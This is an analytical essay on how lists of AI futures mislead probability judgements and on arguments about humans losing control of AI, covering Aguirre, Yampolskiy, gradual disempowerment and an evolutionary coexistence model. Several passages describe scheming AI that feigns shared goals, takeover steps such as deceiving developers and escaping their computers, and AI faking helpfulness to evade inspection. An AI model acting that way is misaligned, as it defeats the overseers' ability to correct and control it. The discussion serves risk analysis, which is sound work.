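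Foresight Institute, a non-profit, thinks much of the discussion of AI's future concentrates on a few prominent possibilities, often involving AGI, short timelines or centralised control. It designed its *AI Pathways* project to correct this imbalance. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two detailed scenarios for the project, drawing on interviews and several rounds of feedback. Both describe futures that people often mention but rarely work out in practical terms.

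The Tool AI pathway explores whether powerful systems with little ability to act on their own could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. One proposal is for national and regional funds to own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories and pay the dividends to citizens. People who could no longer earn a living from work would still have an income and perhaps some influence.

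The other pathway is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Progress continues quickly, but many communities help direct it, and it emphasises technologies that protect people. For example, small electricity networks stay connected to the national grid to earn money and disconnect at once if the grid fails. One problem in the scenario is that wealthy communities can afford several days of backup power while poorer ones remain vulnerable.

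Both futures belong on the right of a two-axis map, but each would be one dot, despite months of work and contributions from 26 named people. The eight takeover routes would add eight dots. A map cannot show how much thought went into each position.

Foresight Institute also had to choose its subjects and interviewees. Nearly all the experts it interviewed preferred something like Tool AI, at least for the near term. A reader responded that only one of 39 people in his own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The two results may be compatible, because the survey option implied a permanent ban. Someone from the project replied that people mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would leave society free to develop AGI later. If so, Tool AI may be a stage on the way to some other future, and would have to appear on GLOBAÏA's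 map as a route.

#### Ordinary and mixed futures

Less dramatic futures are also easy to leave out. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, includes one called "Futurama", in which AI is revolutionary in the way earlier technologies were. People use it for good and bad purposes, and overall it reduces poverty and improves access to health care and education. The harm it causes nearly always results from human carelessness or malice. People feel no more inferior to it than to a car that can outrun them. None of Tegmark's twelve scenarios resembles this one, although many readers would probably put it first on their own list.

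Mixed futures are also missing. One commenter on *60+ Possible Futures* objected that its entries were stable stereotypes and that the real future would probably combine parts of several. In the commenter's example, which is not on the list, AI develops alongside enhanced human minds, with regulatory battles, economic disruption and close calls on the way. Some people end up enhanced, some simulated, some idle in paradise and some left behind. Such a future would be hard to code because different groups would have different amounts of control, but that is no reason to think it less likely than the pure types.

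Tegmark's aims also affect which conclusions his list can support. The Future of Life Institute uses his twelve scenarios as the options in a survey question about which society people would prefer. Such a question works best when each option is distinct and appears once, however many people are expected to choose it. For the takeover stories in the preceding chapter, Tegmark instead tried to cover the full range of speculation he had encountered, and for each story he knew at least one respected AI researcher who considered it a real possibility. This is a sensible way to keep an open mind, but it gives a story with one supporter the same weight as a story with a thousand.

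### What a fair sample would require

A percentage of futures is meaningful only if it is clear what is being counted, which could be all published futures or all consistent combinations of some set of factors. The list has to contain only outcomes or only routes, and its entries should describe the world at roughly the same date. The percentage also depends on whether advanced AI is assumed to arrive. In the coding of *60+ Possible Futures*, AI has at least partial control in 40% of all the futures but in 57% of those with AGI.

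The same rule for dividing futures would have to apply to successes and failures. One rule would separate two futures only if they differed in who makes the major decisions, how well people live, or whether anyone can reverse the situation. The two paperclip futures would then count as one. A treaty against AGI and a prohibitive tax on it would probably count as one future too, if both left an elected government in charge and people equally well off.

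Researchers sampling published futures would need to include lists written to warn, to reassure, to entertain and to help governments plan. They would also need to trace who borrowed from whom, so that they didn't count a popular scenario again each time somebody renamed it. Starting from combinations of factors, as Özcan and colleagues did, avoids much of this borrowing, but their choices about what to exclude and merge would still affect the percentage.

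At least two people should then code the futures separately, using a written rule and the full narratives. Ideally, they would not know which result the researchers expected. They should publish their disagreements, because a case like Protector God can reveal a problem with the rule. The researchers should also report the share under several definitions of control, because the share on the same list can be 29% or 51% depending on the definition.

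Such a study would need some funding and time but no new methods. If it sampled published futures, it would measure how often people who write about AI imagine humans losing control of it.

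## Whether the number of scenarios says anything about likelihood

A count of scenarios doesn't show how likely people are to lose control, which is what readers of a map of futures usually want to know. According to GLOBAÏA, most scenarios involve surrendering control. To conclude from this that people will probably surrender it, a reader must also assume that the scenarios are about equally likely.

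Suppose a list of ten futures covers every possibility, and exactly one of them will happen. People have little control in seven of the ten. If each of those seven has a 5% chance, together they have a 35% chance, and the three futures in which people keep control share the other 65%. People would then probably keep control, even though they have little control in most of the futures on the list. Someone who gave all ten futures equal weight would put the chance of people having little control at 70%.

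Counting outcomes gives the odds for a die because its six faces are physically alike, so each should come up equally often. There is no similar reason to think a treaty against superintelligence is exactly as likely as rule by a hidden AI.

### Equal weights depend on the list

Someone who knows nothing about what will happen can reasonably give every possibility equal weight if people agree on how to count the possibilities. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, call a probability chosen this way an "ignorance prior". Their example is a competition between ten candidates of unknown ability, each of whom gets a 1 in 10 chance of winning. Equal weights are harder to justify for AI scenarios because people don't agree on what counts as one future.

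If a list has four equally weighted futures, one of which is rule by AI, then AI rule has a 25% chance. If that future is split into rule by a kind AI, an indifferent one and a cruel one, the list has six futures, each with a one-in-six chance. The chance of AI rule rises to 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

The *Singularity Possibilities Map*, a website where readers answer about 20 questions to see the future their answers imply, groups 28 scenarios into 13 families of outcomes. If every family were equally likely, each would have a 7.7% chance. If every scenario were equally likely instead, a family with one scenario would have a 3.6% chance and a family with five would have a 17.9% chance. The website's structure gives no reason to prefer either calculation.

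Even the consistent rule for dividing futures that a fair sample would need doesn't make the resulting futures equally likely.

### How lists affect judgement

Most people looking at a map would probably form an impression of how likely the outcomes are without counting the dots. Psychologists have found that the way a list divides the possibilities affects such impressions.

#### Missing branches

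In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. One group of 93 saw the full diagram, and two groups of 29 and 26 saw versions with three branches missing.

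Students who saw the full diagram gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students who saw a diagram without the first three branches should have noticed the gaps and given "all other problems" the sum, 46.8%, but they gave it 14%. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) reports the results for both groups.

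| Who saw the shortened diagram | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, though the mechanics did somewhat better by the study's figures. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for the students. But only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full diagram and 16 with the shortened one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

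A second study by the same team reproduced the main result and also found that people who saw a shortened diagram thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that the main one was availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Listed causes come to mind more easily than unlisted ones. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

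Tegmark's list omits a future in which an ordinary democracy decides against superintelligence, so his readers may give that future too little weight. Adding a dot labelled "everything else" would probably not fix this, since the students had a branch for that purpose and underused it.

#### Splitting an event into parts

Fischhoff and his co-authors also found that people judged a branch more important when the diagram showed it as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained this effect with a general theory that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. An event's judged probability rises when the description spells out what the event includes and falls when it spells out the alternatives. For example, people think a death is more likely to be due to "heart disease,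 cancer, or other natural causes" than to "natural causes", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

One possible explanation is that people take the extra detail as a hint from the researcher. Tversky and Koehler tested this by having each participant take the last digit of a phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A random digit can't be a hint, but the average estimates for all the digits still added up to more than 100%.

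The effect also appears in medicine. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants read case descriptions and estimated the probability of each possible diagnosis, using either a short list ending in a general "other" option or a longer list that broke that option into specific diseases. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they exceeded it with both lists in all three cases, and by more with the longer list.

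However, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the probabilities people assign sometimes add up to less than they should. So although spelling out the ways people could lose control will often make the loss seem more likely, subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate cannot correct for this.

#### The pull of equal weights

Decision analysts often ask experts to assign probabilities to a fixed set of events. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that the answers lean towards equal probabilities for whatever events the analyst lists. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know.

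A hypothetical example shows how much the number of scenarios could affect a forecast. A forecaster's evidence supports a 20% chance that people lose control, but she starts by giving every box on a form equal weight and moves only halfway from there to 20%. If the form has two boxes, "people keep control" and "people lose control", she starts at 50% and ends at 35%. If it has two boxes for keeping control and eight for losing it, she starts at 80% and ends at 50%.

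In 2003, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich had produced a similar effect by rewording a question. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven. When questions were worded the second way, 49% of estimates exactly matched an equal division among all the possibilities, compared with 19% for the first wording. The wording mattered even when people had relevant information. Among participants who had read part of a job candidate's recommendation letter, the median estimate of the candidate's chance of success was 40% with one wording and 23% with the other.

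Ding and Feldman repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans. They found the effect again in most of the questions that asked for a probability, though it was weaker than in 2003. They found no consistent support for it in one of the probability questions or in a study where people chose between two rewards, one riskier than the other. They call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The wording of a list can evidently change the probabilities people give, but there is less reason to think it affects their choices.

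#### Vivid outcomes

Some futures are also easier to picture than others. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how many people die each year from 41 causes. They judged homicide to be about as common as death from stroke, though stroke killed about 11 times as many people. In general, they overestimated dramatic causes of death and underestimated undramatic ones.

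Two newspapers the researchers examined had a similar bias. Their reports of deaths closely tracked people's estimates, even after the researchers allowed for how many people each cause killed. This doesn't prove that newspapers distort people's judgement, since editors may print what readers already care about. But Slovic and colleagues think that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and so seem riskier, whatever the evidence. If they are right, a chart that opens a short story when a reader clicks a dot could make every future on it seem more likely, especially the dramatic ones.

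#### When a list lowers the estimate

A longer list can make an outcome seem less likely. In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor found that people judged a risk to be lower when they saw it broken down into several causes, each with a small probability. In one experiment, participants read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Those who also saw the 58% divided among seven kinds of flea, with figures such as 8% and 10%, rated infection as less likely on average than those who saw only the total.

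*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reproduced the result but traced much of it to a minority of participants. Most people who saw the breakdown still answered close to 58%, while a few answered far lower. The effect was strong among participants who didn't mention the 58% when they explained their answers, and absent among those who did. Some participants had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them.

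GLOBAÏA assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, so the experiments with plain lists are a better guide to how readers will react to its map. But if it gave each of its eight takeover routes a 5% chance, some readers might conclude that the overall risk was about 5%, when it could be several times higher.

### One failure is enough

A more careful argument from the number of scenarios doesn't assume that all scenarios are equally likely. To keep control permanently, people have to avoid every route to losing it for good, so many small risks can add up to a large one.

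Suppose there are eight routes, each with a 5% chance of happening, and they are independent, meaning that whether one happens has no bearing on the others. The chance of avoiding a given route is 0.95, and the chance of avoiding all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. That leaves about a 34% chance that at least one happens.

The answer changes a great deal if the routes are related. The chance that at least one happens is 5% if either all eight happen or none do, and 40%, the sum of their individual chances, if no two can happen together.

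The truth could easily be somewhere in between. Suppose all eight routes require developers to have built powerful AI with goals that conflict with people's, and there is a 10% chance of this. If it happens, each route independently has a 50% chance. Each route then has a 5% chance overall, as before, but the chance of at least one is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5⁸), or just under 10%.

| How the eight routes are related | Chance of at least one |
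|---|---|
| They always happen together | 5% |
| All need the same condition, which has a 10% chance | 10% |
| They are independent | 34% |
| No two can happen together | 40% |

Most published takeover stories involve AI systems with goals that people would reject. A reliable alignment method would block many of them at once, so treating them as independent probably overstates the risk.

Splitting a route doesn't strengthen this argument if the analyst also splits its probability. A route with a 5% chance could become eight versions with a 0.625% chance each, and the total would still be 5%. But an analyst who estimated each version separately might well get a total above 5%, because people tend to give an event a higher probability when they judge its parts.

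#### Finding out whether routes are related

Researchers have no past takeovers to count, but they could study how takeover routes are related by listing what each route requires and looking for shared conditions, such as a certain level of capability, a race between companies or the absence of human inspectors. They could also check whether a single safeguard would stop several routes. Smaller AI failures would provide some evidence too, if the same factors kept causing different kinds of accident.

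They could also ask forecasters how likely the second route would be if people escaped the first. If the routes are independent, the answer stays at 5%. In the example with a shared condition, it falls to about 2.6%, because escaping one route makes it less likely that developers built the dangerous AI. If the two routes could never happen together, it would rise to 5.3%. Forecasters may be poor at such questions, but their answers would at least show which row of the table they have in mind.

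Safeguards can also be related. Shared causes lower the chance that at least one of several hazards strikes, but they raise the chance that every safeguard fails at once. The nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems. Its designers had run the electrical cables for them close together, and one fire damaged all five. If each system had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in 100,000 times. A 1% chance of a fire that disabled them all would make that about a thousand times more likely.

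#### Objections to the argument

Counting defences has the same problem as counting scenarios. An AI trying to take over might have to deceive its developers, escape their computers, acquire resources and defeat anyone who tried to stop it. If each step had a 50% chance of success, given success in the earlier ones, the whole plan would succeed about 6% of the time. But a long list of defences is no better evidence of safety than a long list of routes to disaster is of danger, unless someone has estimated how well each defence works and whether one failure could disable several.

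The claim that one failure is enough also holds only for permanent losses. If people could recover from the losses on four of the eight independent routes, the chance of a permanent loss would be 19% instead of 34%.

GLOBAÏA applies similar arithmetic to years. If p is the risk of disaster each year, the chance of getting through 75 years without one is (1 − p)⁷⁵. GLOBAÏA cites 1 in 10,000 a year as the risk people tolerate from one existing dam, which comes to about 0.75% over 75 years. The formula uses a constant yearly risk, but the risk from AI could rise as systems become more capable or fall as people learn to control them.

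### Counting possible goals

AI researchers have debated a similar counting argument about the goals an AI might have. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form. If a set contains many more Xs than Ys, then something drawn from it will probably be an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". In one version, only a tiny share of the goals a superintelligence could have is compatible with human survival, so it will probably have a goal that isn't.

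Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a version of the counting argument that Carlsmith discussed in a report on scheming. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share people's goals while planning to escape and gain power. The argument is that schemers could have almost any ultimate goal, while an AI that isn't scheming must have benign ones, so there are more possible schemers and scheming is therefore likely.

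Critics apply the same reasoning to overfitting, in which a neural network does well on its training data but badly on new data. A network could fit the same training data in far more bad ways than good ones, so counting the possibilities would imply that trained networks should hardly ever work. Many work well because training favours some solutions over others.

Some people who worry about scheming concede that it makes little sense to treat all possible goals as equally likely. But some of them don't accept the comparison with overfitting. They argue that networks generalise well today because researchers worked hard to find techniques for it, and that nobody yet knows the equivalent techniques for preventing scheming. On this view, anyone who expects the rare good outcome has to explain what will produce it.

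Much of this also applies to counting futures. Governments, companies and voters select among possible futures as training selects among possible goals, and they may strongly favour some that are only single entries in a catalogue. Defenders of counting can still ask what would keep people in control, and pointing to several scenarios in which people stay in control is a poor answer. Counting futures also has a weakness of its own, because the number of scenarios in a catalogue, unlike the range of goals an AI could have, depends on what authors choose to include.

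A catalogue could still be weak evidence of what is likely if authors tend to include futures they have good reason to expect. The evidence is weaker the more often they would write the same kind of list if they were wrong. Suppose a list made up mostly of futures in which people lose control has a 90% chance of appearing if people are going to lose control, and a 75% chance if they aren't, because frightening futures make good stories either way. A reader who put the chance of losing control at 20% before seeing the list should raise it to about 23%.

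## Arguments, models and observed cases of losing control

Some arguments for expecting people to lose control don't depend on how many scenarios anyone has written. One is that superintelligent systems would be too fast and capable for people to supervise. Another is that institutions would stop serving people once they no longer needed human work. Readers can check each premise separately, and events in 2026 provide evidence about some of them.

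### Systems too fast to supervise

Aguirre's 2025 essay *Control Inversion* defines "meaningful human control" of an AI system by five properties:

- Comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing.
- Goal modification: people can change what it is trying to achieve.
- Behavioural boundaries: people can set limits that it keeps to.
- Decision override: people can reverse its decisions.
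- Emergency shutdown: people can switch it off.

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Meaningful control requires all five properties.
2. A superintelligence would think faster, plan better and handle more complexity than its overseers.
3. Overseers who are so badly outmatched could not secure the five properties, whether or not the system opposed them.
4. Competition pushes companies and governments to delegate more to AI and to check it less.
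5. Therefore, on the current path, people would not keep meaningful control of a superintelligence.

Aguirre illustrates the third premise with a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her growing company. While she spends an hour reading a report, just over two days pass for everyone else, and the report may be out of date before she finishes it. Even a completely loyal staff would have to make nearly every decision without her. Aguirre therefore expects people to lose control even if alignment succeeds, though they might still get what they wanted.

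If alignment fails, a capable AI whose goals conflict with those of its overseers might also work against them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) contrasts this with a plane crash, which does terrible damage but doesn't work against the rescuers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives three reasons to expect such systems: developers have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, and some of the imperfectly controlled agents will seek power over people. It calls these premises plausible but not certain. The third is the easiest to doubt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that extra resources or freedom might help a system with its task, but that this depends on the system and its constraints. A capable AI therefore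 wouldn't necessarily seek power.

The best reply to Aguirre is an argument from RISE, a Swedish research institute, that people can control an AI system without seeing everything it does. They need signals good enough to act on, at the right time and level of detail. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive without understanding every contract she has signed. The slow executive could also set a rule in advance that the company stops work unless she renews its budget. She would then need to be awake only for each renewal.

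Aguirre's fourth premise is a reason to doubt that anyone would keep such a rule, since a company that stopped whenever its owner was slow would lose business to one that didn't. RISE describes an experiment that supports this doubt. AI agents spent two weeks building a large software product with little human involvement. When they had to validate every intermediate result perfectly before moving on, they got stuck in repetitive loops, and they made progress only after the rules allowed imperfect work. RISE uses the experiment to argue against demanding total oversight, but the experiment also shows why a developer in a hurry would relax the checks, including ones that mattered.

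Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same contest as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to restrain them, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). The gap widens when capability grows faster than control, but they warn that this doesn't prove control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than necessary. They also warn that a constant gap may already be unsafe. There is no agreed scale for either quantity, so nobody can yet use the formula to tell how close people are to losing control.

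Aguirre allows for one way developers might keep control of a superintelligence. They would formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification, and expand its abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice. So even on his account, losing control depends partly on how people choose to build the technology.

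### Whether people can have both control and safety

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes the more sweeping claim that no arrangement could give people both control and safety. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an instruction, because exercise would do them good.

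Each step spares the passenger some of the consequences of a careless order but leaves more of the decision to the car. Yampolskiy argues that if people have the final say, AI can do harm on their orders, because people sometimes give contradictory or malicious instructions. If AI has the final say, he argues, people aren't in control. He concludes that "neither option provides control and safety".

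This argument doesn't show that the top right corner of a two-axis map must be empty of futures with a superintelligence. It shows that people who keep control could use it badly, not that they will. Yampolskiy reaches the stronger conclusion because he thinks partial safety doesn't count when humanity's existence is at stake. By that standard, a world without AI isn't safe either, because people already have nuclear weapons. A future in which people governed themselves and made serious mistakes but lived well could still go in the top right corner.

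The two premises also leave out shared control. A person could have a veto over some of an AI's actions, and the AI could refuse some of the person's orders. Many human institutions divide power this way, although none has had to restrain something far more capable than its members. Yampolskiy would reply that any arrangement needs a rule for who wins when the two sides disagree. But a constitution can give the person the final say on some questions and the AI the final say on others.

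Yampolskiy also quotes a claimed proof that nobody could control all advanced AI at once. Even if developers proved that one system was safe, somebody could copy the program, remove its safeguards and distribute the altered version, which nobody could then recall. The argument assumes that no one could prevent the copying or distribution. It also concerns stopping every unsafe AI in the world, which is much harder than controlling a particular one.

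Yampolskiy also quotes researchers who are more hopeful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, admits that when he called something impossible, he always meant "I can't see any way to do that", not that he had a mathematical proof. A single working design would refute the claim that no design could ever work. Paul Christiano argues that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it can't be solved. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter note that people have one major advantage over a superintelligence, because its designers choose its goals. Yampolskiy objects that the optimists offer mostly personal opinions, though he says the pessimists he quotes lack rigorous proofs too.

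Yampolskiy acknowledges that losing control need not mean disaster. His second option, in which AI decides everything, would include Protector God. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give to anyone who used it, and how easily they could create dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI escaped control. If he is right, perfectly obedient systems could still lead to catastrophe. A future on the right of the map, where humans have more control, could therefore still be at the bottom, where wellbeing is low.

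### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control as AI takes over the work that gives them influence, even if the AI systems never outwit or disobey anyone. Neither of the two earlier arguments explains how this could happen.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people act on purpose, for example by voting or striking, and partly because these systems can't run without human work.
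2. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and competition will push organisations to use it.
3. Systems that need people less will have less reason to serve them, and strikes and boycotts will have less effect.
4. Losses in one area will cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend some of the money on persuading governments to allow it.
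5. Therefore, people could permanently lose their influence without a takeover or any sudden jump in AI capability.

The paper's everyday example is coffee. Thousands of strangers grow, ship and brew it for a customer they don't care about, because the customer can pay, and most customers can pay because they work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and roughly 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. If AI did the work, money would by default no longer go mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers wanted. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens' labour and have less incentive to represent them.

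Kulveit and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could begin before AI can replace anyone. If people expect machines to do a job in ten years, fewer will train for it and employers will spend less on teaching it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes it more attractive to use AI. A society could therefore become dependent on AI while still debating whether it should.

People could lose control and still live comfortably, at least for a time. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households direct 70 of them through their spending. The economy then grows tenfold to 1,000 units, but households direct only 14%, or 140 units. People are twice as rich, while AI systems and their owners direct almost everything else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. On a two-axis map, the society would move left (less control) and up (more wellbeing). In absolute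 disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, and the society moves towards the bottom left corner.

#### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose their jobs or their say in politics usually notice, and they may organise, vote, protest or refuse to use a product. Others may organise against them. Countries also adopt technology at different speeds. Jedlička expects such reactions to make the path of AI development branch, reverse or change suddenly.

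Beliefs about AI also matter, whatever the technology can do. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. In the same way, the expectation of superintelligence could set off a political upheaval before anyone built it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". It would interrupt the gradual decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it would not necessarily leave people with more control. A conflict could lead to a ban on dangerous systems, or it could lead frightened governments to hand over military decisions to AI sooner.

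Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They expect people to try to use laws and public opinion to protect their economic position, and the companies that profit from AI to use both against them. Opposition has often worked because rulers needed something from their opponents, but a general strike would not stop production in a country where machines did all the work. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since people would have to act while their labour still mattered, and a gradual process might not give them an obvious moment to start.

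The first premise is also open to question. Rich countries look after many people who don't work, including pensioners and people with severe disabilities. Norway remained a democracy after it began to earn large sums from oil, which requires relatively few workers. These cases show that a state can serve people whose labour it doesn't need, if its laws and customs were already good. But Norway still needs nurses, soldiers and tax officials, and its pensioners have votes and working relatives. Kulveit and colleagues say people have underestimated the importance of human labour because nobody has seen a society without it. For the same reason, there is no evidence of what such a society would do.

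### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, dispute how fast all this could happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They argue that a technology changes the world when people adopt it, not when researchers invent it. They expect adoption to be slow because organisations have to change how they work, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that people can restrain a capable system in many ways that don't require outthinking it. They conclude that society will probably have decades to adapt, and that people can stay in charge throughout.

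Electricity is their best-known example. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, because the benefits came only when owners redesigned their buildings and work around the motors. A company that buys an AI system may similarly have to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before it can rely on the system for anything important.

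Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. A brilliant system with no access to money, networks or machinery has little power. Developers and users can audit and monitor a system, give it only the permissions its task requires, and build in devices that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI in these ways. They also doubt that competition always rewards carelessness. For instance, some self-driving car companies with poor safety records left the business, while a more careful one expanded.

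This directly answers Kulveit and colleagues' second premise and Aguirre's fourth, but it works better for some uses than others. A hospital has regulators, patients and insurers who can punish a bad decision, while a laboratory that uses AI to write its own software has fewer people to satisfy. Adoption can therefore be slow across the economy but fast in the few companies where losing control would be most dangerous. Withholding a permission from one system can also fail as a protection if somebody grants it to the next system without thinking.

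In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster progress. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it matched people in all areas, and that AI this capable would not be normal if it came into use in the near future. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor did not withdraw their forecast of slow change, but the statement makes it harder to cite them as saying that people would keep control of a superintelligence that arrived soon.

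### A model of people and AI evolving together

Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when institutions stop needing people. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested, more hopefully, that machines might treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao (2026) test this idea with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They borrow from evolutionary biology because the behaviour of AI systems that attract money and users spreads as those systems are copied more often than others.

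*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), an earlier and less formal argument, predicts that the AI agents that spread most successfully will be selfish. They would manipulate their overseers and embed themselves in power grids and financial systems, where people would find them hard to switch off. Lo and Zhao find that selection can also favour AI that helps people, but only under certain conditions.

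#### The assumptions

- AI systems belong to families that share a design. Each copy either helps people or spends all its resources on making more copies. Families differ in the share of copies that help.
- Helping costs a copy a fraction c of the resources it would otherwise spend on copying itself.
- In each cycle of training and deployment there is a probability p of a shock, such as a failure of shared computers, that hits the whole family at once.
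- After a shock, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. The family may also be able to restore some copies by itself.
- Helpful AI makes the human population grow faster and selfish AI makes it grow more slowly. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people.

Helping people works like insurance in this model. A helpful copy loses a little in normal times but has a better chance of being rescued after a shock. If a is the family's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it, selection favours a family in which the share of helpful copies is

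f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. The formula applies when people are better than chance at telling the two kinds apart (s above 0.5) and give no rewards between shocks. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for people's mistakes, because selfish copies sometimes get rescued for free. The third subtracts for self-reliance.

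Suppose shocks come in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. If people never make mistakes and the AI can't restore itself, 20% of copies help. If people are right 95% of the time, the share drops to about 15%. If the AI can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can, the share falls to 4%, and it reaches zero once the AI's ability is about 13% of people's. Even if people never made mistakes, the share would reach zero once the AI's ability was about 20% of theirs. AI can therefore lose any evolutionary reason to help before it becomes fully independent.

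Butler was only partly right. If people rescue all AI equally, AI's dependence on people produces no helpful behaviour, because selfish families of AI benefit from a thriving human population as much as helpful families do. But if people also reward helpful copies in normal times, by enough to make up for what the copies lose by helping, selection favours families in which every copy helps.

#### Who survives

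People survive only if enough of the copies help. The share required depends on how much good helpful AI does and how much harm selfish AI does. If the two effects are equally strong and grow without limit as AI spreads, at least half the copies must help. In the example above, selection never favours a share above 20%, so the AI would keep some helpful behaviour, but people would still decline.

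Lo and Zhao derive four long-run patterns. "Unaided growth" in the table means that AI could outgrow the human population without any human help.

| Pattern | Conditions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Unaided growth, and the favoured share of helpful copies is above the required share | Both populations keep growing |
| People die out | Unaided growth, and the favoured share is below the required share | AI outgrows people, whose numbers fall towards zero |
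| AI stays dependent | AI can't restore itself, and people's ability to restore it falls with their numbers | People don't decline to zero; if they can no longer restore AI at all, the next shock destroys it |
| Race | Unaided growth, and a larger human population can restore more AI | People survive if the favoured share ever passes the required share; otherwise, barring a borderline case, they die out |

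Two processes can push a world from the first pattern to the second. If people can restore only a fixed amount of AI, each copy gets less help from them as AI multiplies, until helping people no longer benefits the AI. People can also free-ride on each other. Checking how an AI behaves takes effort, but everyone gains if AI becomes more helpful, so people who don't check do better than those who do, and eventually nobody checks.

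Luck can decide the result of the race. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting point and different random shocks. In 52% of them, the share of helpful copies passed the required level within ten human generations. Frequent early shocks helped because they held back the AI population while the human population grew.

#### When people no longer decide which AI gets copied

For now, people choose which systems to train, fund and deploy. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that blocks some of the copies of any AI people judge to be selfish. If the penalty is too weak, selfishness remains an advantage. If it is too strong, faking helpfulness or escaping inspection becomes safer than being honestly helpful, because people sometimes punish helpful AI by mistake. In their example, where people misjudge 10% of systems, genuine helpfulness wins only if the penalty blocks between about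 12% and 56% of copies.

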